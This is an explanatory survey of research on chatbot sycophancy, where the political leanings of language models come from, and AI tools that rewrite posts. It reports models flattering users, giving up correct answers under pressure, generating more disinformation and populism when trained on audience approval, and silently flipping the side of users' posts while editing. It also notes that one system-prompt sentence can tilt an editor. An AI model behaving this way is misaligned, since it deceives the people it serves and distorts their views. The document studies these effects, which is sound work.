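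A third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of validation and facts separately. When the chatbots supplied facts, validating ones made attitudes more extreme than questioning ones did. Without facts, the two kinds of chatbot did not differ in this effect. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports a compatible result from an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a less familiar subject. One-sided information strongly affected attitudes, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller but still significant effect. A developer who removed the compliments but kept the one-sided information would probably leave the larger effect in place.

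Sycophancy can also affect judgements outside politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even one interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a personal conflict. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, the sycophantic model used in its live conversations endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models, so this effect may not require an unusually agreeable chatbot. However, the experiments compared the sycophantic model with one altered to be less sycophantic, not with having no conversation.

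*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general polarising effect. In the study, 1,510 people made decisions drawn from a set of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or decided alone.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to polarise choices.

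The proposed explanation is that even a flattering adviser mentions things people had not thought of. In support of this, answers to questions with a correct solution improved by 0.12 standard deviations. But few people connect how they divide three dollars with their identity or political party, and they can learn more from a chatbot about such a task than about gun control. Only a few of the tasks touched on public policy, including one about a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation.

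Naveed and Fain studied opinions on policy with 200 people, who discussed content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model ran either in a default version with no added instructions or with a system prompt that made it objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. People changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the default one, although this difference became less certain after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a shift of two or three points like the one Rathje's team found.

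In experiments, chatbots told to take the user's side can make political attitudes slightly more extreme, mainly through the facts they select. The default models in these experiments flatter people, but nobody has shown that these models make political attitudes more extreme. All the experiments involved short conversations, so they don't show what happens to someone who talks politics with the same chatbot for a year.

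### Training models to win an audience

A company might also train on approval because its rivals might do so, even if it disliked the results. El and Zou (2025) simulated this pressure in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who each compared two messages and chose one. The researchers trained each model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

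GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for the second method. An untrained model playing against itself would win 50% of contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
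| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The share of campaign statements with populist rhetoric also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Given one candidate's biography, a model wrote a vague line about defending the Constitution before training and an attack on the "radical progressive left" afterward. The models had been instructed to stay truthful, so the falsehoods were emergent within the simulation. A campaign manager who read these results and still trained a model this way would be accepting a foreseen side effect.

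Qwen's 188.6% rise in social media disinformation was from a low base, going from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, while Llama's disinformation fell as its popularity grew. The abstract also lists a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, but these figures come from different models. Llama gained the vote share, while Qwen showed both increases under a training method that raised its vote share by only 2.4 points.

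El and Zou checked whether the simulated audience for Llama's sales pitches behaves like a real one. Real people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. But they only read the descriptions. A customer who buys a watch case because a pitch calls it silicone may later find out that it isn't, leave a bad review and shop elsewhere. El and Zou did not compare the simulated voters or social media users with real ones, who might also know enough to reject an invented fact.

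Some of the results changed when El and Zou described members of the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The models still became more persuasive, and populism rose by 19.3% on average and misleading sales claims by 18.0%. But disinformation in the election task showed no average change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The finding on populism therefore looks fairly robust, at least among simulated people, unlike the finding on election disinformation.

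The experiment also had few features of a real market. During training, the competing messages were two drafts by the same model. No rival firm adapted, no opponent exposed a lie and no customer came back. El and Zou also did not train a model to please an audience without competition, which would have shown what competition adds. Their result is further evidence of what training on approval does. The claim that markets will force companies into such training rests on a separate argument, that companies that hold back will lose. That is plausible, and the European parties that complained to Facebook described a similar pressure, but El and Zou assumed it and did not test it.

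El and Zou encountered one safeguard when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. The company rejected the job because it concerned elections. OpenAI had no comparable restriction on sales or social media, and anyone can download an open-weight model and train it without permission.

### Countermeasures and current models

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for users. In its first account, OpenAI said it would revise its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, let users choose among several personalities, and weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

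Training chatbots on long-term satisfaction may be safer than training them on an immediate thumbs-up, since people may come to regret bad advice. But a longer horizon also rewarded the simulated recommenders for changing their users, and Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-horizon training improve. The risk depends largely on whether OpenAI measures satisfaction by asking people what they think on reflection or by counting how many of them stay.

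Models released since then are still sycophantic by default. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini matched the user's stated view 71.7% to 79.9% of the time on three sets of questions, where a neutral model would score 50%. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer, it ended with the correct answer on 59.6% of questions. The objective system prompt raised that figure to 81.9%, and the strongly sycophantic one cut it to 8.7%. All versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test without such pressure, so the default model was giving up answers it could get right.

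That is one small model, but it does not seem unusual. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Their own ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average, and they found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. If competition were driving companies to ever greater flattery, the comparison should have shown such a trend.

Users' preferences may explain why it did not. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Those in Naveed and Fain's study rated the sycophantic versions no better than the default, but rated the objective version lower for respect and satisfaction. Rathje's team found that people preferred validating chatbots to ones that challenged them. Companies thus have little to gain from making chatbots more flattering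 than they are now, and may lose approval by making them much less so. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study could have been objecting partly to a colder tone, which the instructions did not separate from disagreement. If so, a developer might be able to make a chatbot agree with users less without losing their approval, as long as its tone stayed warm.

The sycophancy that remains is harder to call unforeseen than that of the April 2025 update, because developers know about it, researchers have published ways to measure it, and a system prompt substantially reduces it in at least one model. OpenAI says it wants less sycophancy, and no published evidence suggests that any developer wants its chatbot to harden people's political views. But if a company measures how much a new model agrees with users and releases it because they like that agreement, the company has accepted a foreseen side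 effect.

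## Where the political leanings of language models come from

A sycophantic chatbot adopts the political views of whoever is talking to it. Most language models also have a political leaning of their own, which appears when the user has expressed no view. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and scored their answers from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models averaged between +19 and +39. The eighth, Musk's Grok, averaged −7.8, but its answers varied too much to reliably distinguish that average from zero.

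A language model's political lean might come from the text used in pre-training, from post-training, or from outsiders who publish text that developers then collect. A developer who wanted the lean would also produce it through the choice of text or through post-training. Finding the stage at which a lean appears therefore narrows down the causes but does not show whether anyone chose it.

### Political text in the training data

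Developers seldom publish their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose data are public and do not overlap. The researchers randomly sampled documents, excluding code and mathematics, and had two other language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

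| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Later pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
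| Preferred and rejected answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than nine in ten documents were neutral, but left-leaning text outnumbered right-leaning text in every collection. The labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true skew may be larger. A separate count, based on the known politics of news sites, also showed more left-leaning text in the three collections where the researchers could make it.

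They then compared the text with what the models say. They took 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare on at least three days a week. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, across 72 combinations of wording and instructions. The researchers used these answers to calculate a score between −1 (always opposed) and 1 (always in favour) for each of eight policy areas, including migration, welfare and the environment.

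The documents received scores on the same scale. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the score is (S − O)/(S + O), so 30 documents in favour of a larger welfare state and 10 against would give 0.5. Across the eight policy areas, the average correlation between a model's scores and those of its training data was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model and 0.96 after training on example answers. Falcon 2's was 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia often failed to give a valid answer.

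This fits the idea that models get their political leanings from what people have written, but it is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. Each correlation is based on only eight policy areas. The four pre-training collections are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their scores, that Falcon 2's opinions would probably match OLMo 3's data almost as well as Falcon 2's own. Something else could also make web authors and models agree, such as widespread public support for protecting the environment. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown that changing the text would change the model.

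Different organisations assembled and filtered the four collections in different ways, yet all four lean left. If one developer's politics had produced the skew, the others' data should look different. A simpler explanation than deliberate design is that left-leaning writing is more common in the material that developers can easily collect.

Post-training could still have added to the lean. OLMo 3's post-training data contained less political content than its pre-training data, but that content leaned further left. The example answers took significantly stronger positions than the pre-training text did in five of the eight policy areas. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies, mostly about US politics, found that models lean further left after post-training. But *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*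 (2025) found small or moderate changes on most questions, and some reversals. For example, two Llama models switched sides on a question about stay-at-home parenting.

### Preferences between countries

Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that one kind of political bias comes almost entirely from post-training. They tested seven pairs of models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Each pair consisted of a base model and the chat model the same company made from it.

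The models had to take sides in short invented incidents. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down. A says the pilot made a navigation error, and B says the intrusion was deliberate. The model answers "A" or "B" when asked which country acted more justifiably, and again when asked which acted less justifiably. The researchers filled in real country names, in both orders, and recorded the probability the model gave to each letter. Of 79 scenarios, they kept the 31 in which models usually switched answers between the two questions, as a model with a real preference should.

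They report the results as log-odds. Suppose a model gives China a probability of 75% and the other country 25%. The odds in China's favour are 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Zero means no preference, a negative number means a preference for the other country, and each additional point multiplies the odds in China's favour by about 2.7.

| Model | Company | Base model | Chat model | Change |
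|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen changed the most. Its base model's score corresponds to a probability of about 46% for China, and its chat model's score to about 95%, or odds of 18 to 1. The 3.06 change in score multiplies the odds by about 21. The paper's abstract describes an 18-fold shift, but that figure matches the chat model's odds rather than the change in odds.

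The three Western models, Mistral from France and Llama 3 and Gemma from the United States, moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04 points. Three Chinese models moved towards China, so six of the seven models shifted in what Bladon and Bent regard as the maker's direction.

Seven models are too few to be sure of this pattern. If each model were equally likely to shift in either direction, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives p = 0.032. GLM may not belong among the six, because its base model had much stronger preferences between countries than the other base models, and post-training weakened them. The researchers suspect that the published "base" version had already received some post-training. Without GLM the count is five of six, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven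 about 22% of the time.

Leaning in "the maker's direction" also does not mean favouring the maker's country. The French-made Mistral was clearly unfavourable to France when questioned in English (−1.46) but mildly favourable when questioned in French (+0.45). The Western models disfavoured China least when its opponent was the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a pro-American bias in Llama 3 and Gemma.

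Qwen's preference for China was about as strong in routine disputes over trade or fishing waters as in disputes over sovereignty or nuclear programmes. Qwen also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one with an English-sounding name, Bretherland. But the preference weakened when the researchers let the model explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering. Its log-odds fell to +0.84, and it chose China only about as often as China's opponent. The preference that ordinary users encounter may therefore be much smaller than the headline figure.

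All these models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The base models may also have preferences that the test did not detect. A base model has not learned to answer questions, and one that always favoured the letter A, whatever the countries, would look perfectly neutral once the researchers averaged the results for both orders of the countries. They acknowledge that post-training may partly reveal an existing preference, but think this is less likely for Qwen, whose base model almost always gave a usable answer.

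### Whether the two studies conflict

Ceron's team found political leanings already present in most base models, while Bladon and Bent found little before post-training. Both findings can be right because the teams measured different things. Ceron's team asked about issues such as childcare and migration, and a model can absorb opinions on those directly from published text. Bladon and Bent asked about invented events, such as an aircraft incident between China and Canada, so the model had to generalise from text about other things. The two teams also questioned base models differently, one by collecting thousands of written answers and the other by reading the probabilities the model assigned to two letters.

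The results are more similar than they first appear. In OLMo 3, post-training mostly strengthened a lean that the base model already had. Bladon and Bent's figures allow a similar reading for some models. All seven base models, including the Chinese ones, scored below zero on China, although some scores were too close to zero to count as biased. Post-training pushed the three Western models and Yi further in that direction, so it may have amplified something they had learned from text. Qwen, Baichuan and GLM moved the opposite way. Pre-training explains these three least well, and only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China.

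The title's contrast between humans and data is also too sharp. Much of post-training consists of showing a model more text, and for OLMo 3 that text was the most politically skewed of all.

### How post-training can shift a model unintentionally

A company controls its post-training far more closely than it controls the web, so a shift at this stage could be the company's choice. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell from their data whether the shift was deliberate or a side effect of training for other goals, such as helpfulness or avoiding harm.

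The people who rate answers are one possible source. A company may ask them only which of two answers is more reasonable. If most of them grew up with the same news and schoolbooks, they may find answers that take their own country's side more reasonable, and the model will learn to produce such answers. A company that gave the same instructions to raters in another country might get a model with different leanings.

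Developers also use answers written by one language model to train another, because this is cheaper than paying people to write them. The new model can inherit the older one's politics, even if their developers have nothing in common politically. Rewarding truthfulness could also shift a model's politics. For example, a developer might reward a model for saying that human activity is warming the climate. People who accept that claim also tend to support environmental regulation, and their writing often combines the two. The model might therefore become more favourable to such regulation, although the developer rewarded only accuracy.

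*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) traced some of OLMo 3's arbitrary choices to individual training examples. The prompts asked for things like a random butterfly or film and deliberately avoided anything important, so the results are not direct evidence about political leanings, but they show how a model can pick up a preference from its training data. When asked for a random big cat, the base model's most frequent answer was "lion", which it gave 31% of the time. After training on example answers, the model said "tiger" 87% of the time. The training data contained an exercise asking for a random big cat in one word, with a rule about how often another word could appear, and the example answer was "Tiger". The exercise was meant to teach the model to follow rules about wording, and whoever included it probably did not intend to affect which cat the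 model named.

Vo and colleagues could find such an example for only a small fraction of the choices. Most of the choices probably come from patterns spread over many documents. If so, an unintended political lean would be just as hard to trace. They also found that preferences that stayed the same when the question was reworded were more often present in the base model, while post-training mainly added preferences that depended on the exact question. Nobody has shown that this is true of political leanings, but the finding is a reason to distrust any measurement based on a single wording.

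In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically prominent people and judged how positively each model portrayed them. The portrayals differed between models from Western countries, China, Russia and Arabic-speaking countries, and between languages. Models from the United States differed among themselves on progressive values. The creators' ideology is one explanation for the regional differences, but models from one region may also share training text, raters and laws, so the differences do not show that a company set out to promote its own views.

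### Chinese content rules

Chinese law provides evidence of intention that is missing elsewhere. Article 4 of the government's 2023 interim rules for generative AI requires providers to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, according to the translation in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had done so, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

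Technical standards turn these principles into instructions for developers. A 2024 standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. Under a draft national standard, available as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, developers were not to collect training data from any source in which more than 5% of the information was "illegal and unhealthy". CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) explains that a separate draft on training data defined safety to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The final version of the general standard took effect in November 2025, but CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) questions how strictly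 officials can enforce its more demanding provisions in such a fast-moving industry.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) measured how models behave under these rules. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five US ones, 100 times each. The questions came mainly from subjects that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media or Wikipedia, and from reports by Human Rights Watch. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the US models refused more than 3% of the time.

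Some of the answers Chinese models did give were badly wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese models refused questions simply because they had learned from a censored internet. If so, a model should refuse much less often in English, where it can draw on uncensored text. Questions in Chinese did produce more refusals than questions in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and US models. The gap between models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not just worse at answering questions about China. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect in August 2023. This suggests that the rules may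 have increased refusals, though the evidence comes from a single model.

The study compares existing models, so it cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals. Later evidence is also more mixed. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) measured the gap between refusals of political and non-political requests, and found no statistically significant difference in that gap between Chinese and US models. But when it changed only the country named in otherwise identical requests, the Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse if the country was China. This second test is more informative, because general caution about politics would not make refusals depend on the country.

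*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some apparent refusals came from models saying that they did not know the politician in question, so not every refusal is censorship. Even so, the published rules, the mandatory assessments and the sensitivity to China are together strong evidence that many of the refusals are intended. A company that complies only to get permission to operate still intends the refusals as a means to that end.

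The same rules explain Qwen's preference for China less well. Bladon and Bent left out the most heavily censored subjects, such as Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, and still found a strong lean towards China. The law also forbids content that harms the nation's image, and a company that trained a model to avoid such content might end up with one that takes China's side in any dispute. But models from Baichuan, Zhipu AI and 01.AI, which are also Chinese companies, ended up near neutral or unfavourable to China, so the lean in Alibaba's Qwen was not an automatic result of Chinese law.

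### State media in the training data

Governments can also influence models they do not regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced text from China's media system into the data and answers of Western models. They began with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had either scripted or distributed through an official app. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for long passages that overlapped with these articles.

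About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and around 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by continuing the pre-training of Llama 2, whose original training data contained little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news about the same subjects and from the same dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave each version standard post-training in English, asked it questions in Chinese about China's government, and compared its answers with those of the original model.

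All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, and scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it was. The version trained on the most scripted news answered that it was not, and called China a democracy.

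Because the researchers changed the training text themselves, this experiment provides causal evidence, while the OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 results are only correlations. It also counts against the strongest version of Bladon and Bent's thesis, since a preference learned in pre-training survived post-training. However, the researchers trained a finished model on a concentrated set of one kind of text. The size of the effect could be quite different in commercial models, where such text is mixed into an enormous collection from the start.

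Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but only about half the time when the questions had nothing to do with China. The researchers then tested models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when answering in its language rather than English.

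Messing, who co-wrote the study, later repeated the tests on newer models and found the same pattern. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same relationship for GPT-5.5. This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, but the Llama experiment makes it more plausible that the training text affects the answers.

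The newer tests also help separate this effect from a developer's own interventions. A lean that comes from text in one language should be strongest in that language, as it was in the Llama experiment. But Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favoured China in both Chinese and English, more so than any of the other eight models he compared. Chinese-language text alone would not easily produce that result, nor would it explain why the refusals in Pan and Xu's study depended more on a model's origin than on the language of the question. Both findings suggest that the companies' own training or filtering contributed.

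State text probably has the most influence in languages with little other writing online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million articles from state media, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the language of a Muslim minority in western China. A developer who wants a model to speak Uyghur has little other text to use and may not employ anyone who can recognise the state articles.

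Chinese officials scripted the news to influence readers, but Waight and colleagues believe that its effect on language models has so far been indirect and unintentional. The developers of the models they tested also appear not to have designed this effect, but it will be harder to call it emergent now that the findings are public.

Publicity about the study may also change what governments do. An official who has read it could publish text specifically for developers to collect, or set up ordinary-looking websites to carry it. The influence on the model would then be deliberate, although the official would not control the model and the developer might never notice. The study suggests that this would work best with a large volume of text, consistent phrasing and a language spoken mainly in one country. An English-language campaign would have to compete with far more material.

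### Government and company demands for neutrality

The US government has treated political bias mainly as something that developers put into their models. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directed federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

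The order applies only to judgements encoded "intentionally", which excludes much of what researchers have measured. If OLMo 3 leans left because left-leaning text is more common in its data, nobody encoded a judgement in the order's sense. An agency that found the same lean in a commercial model would need evidence of the company's aims, which the model's answers cannot provide. The order covers government purchases, not what companies offer the public.

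Developers have adopted their own neutrality policies. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue a political agenda, and Anthropic has said that it rewards Claude in training for answers that don't identify it as either conservative or liberal. Both companies published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI looked for signs such as a model presenting political opinions as its own or covering only one side, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any. Because that percentage includes answers unrelated to politics, it is a poor measure of how ChatGPT handles political questions. Anthropic gave Claude pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checked whether it helped equally well with both.

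A model can do well on such tests and still lean politically. It might help a Democrat and a Republican equally well with their speeches but favour one side's policies when it has to take a position itself, which is closer to what *PoliticsBench* measured. A lean may also appear only in other tasks, such as editing a user's post, so a company's choice of test determines which kind of lean it will notice.

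Asking a model to be neutral may not fully remove its political leanings. Bladon and Bent gave Qwen a system prompt telling it to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. Its preference for China fell by 56% when it was asked which country had acted more justifiably, and by 36% when it was asked which had acted less justifiably. A developer who wanted to remove the rest would probably have to change the training.

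Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document the composition of their training data so that outsiders can trace a model's behaviour to its sources. Few commercial developers publish enough for anyone to do this. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend balancing left and right in the data, and they consider complete neutrality impossible, since giving every opinion an equal chance could mean allowing defences of Nazism. A developer who corrects an unintended lean still has to choose which disagreements call for balance and which have a right answer.

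## AI tools that rewrite and explain posts

A language model's political lean can also reach people who never ask a chatbot anything. For more than two years, until 2026, LinkedIn offered users a button that rewrote their draft posts. Such a tool can change what a person appears to think. X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which Grok adds context to other people's posts and can change how readers understand them.

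In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found one slant in posts edited by AI models and another in Grok's explanations of posts. Apparently nobody chose the first, but the researchers traced the second to one sentence in X's instructions.

### How editing changed the opinion in a post

The editing experiment covered nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) and 13 contested topics. The models either improved old Twitter posts or turned one-sentence arguments from the web into posts. Their system prompt included an instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. The requests were ordinary, such as polishing a post or making it more engaging.

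The researchers scored opinions with embedding models, which convert a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, they averaged the lists of human texts labelled "in favour" and those of texts labelled "against". A new text scored near 1 if it was much closer to the "in favour" average and near 0 if it was much closer to the "against" average. They combined the scores from five embedding models, giving the more accurate models more weight. The combined score classified 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the web arguments correctly. The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's.

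One Twitter user sarcastically called ice cracking in summer "SO ALARMING" and added the hashtag #climatechangehoax. The post scored 0.21 for acknowledging climate change. A Ministral model rewrote the post as sincere alarm and replaced the hashtag with #ClimateAction, and the new version scored 0.97.

On average, across equal numbers of posts from each side, Google's Gemma 3 12B moved opinions in favour of abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. The other models were broadly similar, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant bias. In a summary for the public, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) add that the models tended to favour gun control and marijuana legalisation and to oppose the death penalty.

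These averages leave out edits that switched a post to the other side, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. But such switches were common on some topics and were mostly in one direction. The table shows the share of texts that Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the experiment, each switched.

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
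|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

On feminism and climate change, Luna preserved the author's side much more often than Gemma did. But it turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into posts that scored as favouring it. On atheism, Luna switched the side of only a few posts, slightly more often in the opposite direction to Gemma's switches.

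Some of these shifts are partly artefacts of the scoring, which measures how closely a text resembles typical posts from each side. One Twitter user's joke about being scared of ending up as a vicar scored 0.23 on atheism. Another Gemma model's rewrite added a request for prayers and scored 0.06. The rewrite sounds more religious, but it expresses almost the same opinion of atheism. The researchers suggest repeating the measurement with human readers.

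### Why similar shifts do not prove a shared cause

The five companies' models shift posts in similar directions on many topics, and a common cause is a more plausible explanation than separate decisions by each company to steer opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest overlap in the models' internet training text as a possible cause. This fits the earlier finding that training collections from different organisations have very similar political content. It also fits the behaviour of Qwen, which differed sharply from Western models in disputes involving China but edited posts on feminism and gun control much as they did.

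However, nobody retrained these models on different text to see whether the shifts would disappear. Shared web text may be the cause, but the models may also have learned these habits from older models' answers or from human raters, who may like similar qualities in an answer wherever they work.

One such quality is a cheerful tone. A habit of making posts more positive might explain why Gemma moved posts in favour of both Clinton and Trump, which is hard to attribute to a political lean. Many attacks on a politician or a movement are angry, and an editor who removes the anger may also remove some of the opposition. The same habit could help to explain why most of the models shifted posts against atheism, even though they were favourable when the researchers asked them for a statement about it. Religious posts often express hope and gratitude, which a model trained to sound warm might amplify.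 Nobody has tested this explanation, and it works less well for gun control.

The scoring could make the models look more alike than they are, because the same embedding models scored every company's output. If the scores rise whenever a text becomes more polished, they will rise for all nine models. To check that the scores respond to politics, the researchers added a sentence to Gemma's system prompt assigning it a political position, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The biases moved in the expected directions, and the shift in favour of abortion weakened or reversed as the sentence became more conservative. This supports the method, although it doesn't rule out a constant error. It also shows that an operator could deliberately produce a tilt by adding one sentence to the system prompt.

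Across models and topics, the opinions models stated directly correlated only moderately with the biases they introduced when editing (r = 0.41). On atheism, a company that used its chatbot's stated opinions to predict its editing tool's bias would usually get the direction wrong.

On present evidence, the editing tilt appears to be emergent. The researchers gave the instruction to preserve meaning, so the experiment does not show how LinkedIn instructed its own tool or whether LinkedIn checked the results.

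### How a network could amplify a small shift

An edit that moves one post slightly may matter more if other people read the post, adjust their views and then write posts that the same model edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this by extending a standard model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person's opinion is a number between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and everyone updates it in rounds:

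xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼyⱼ(t)

- xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and xᵢ(0) is the opinion that person started with.
- λᵢ is person i's stubbornness, the weight they keep putting on their starting opinion.
- Wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j. Each person's shares add up to 1.
- yⱼ(t) is the opinion that others see in person j's post after the AI has edited it.

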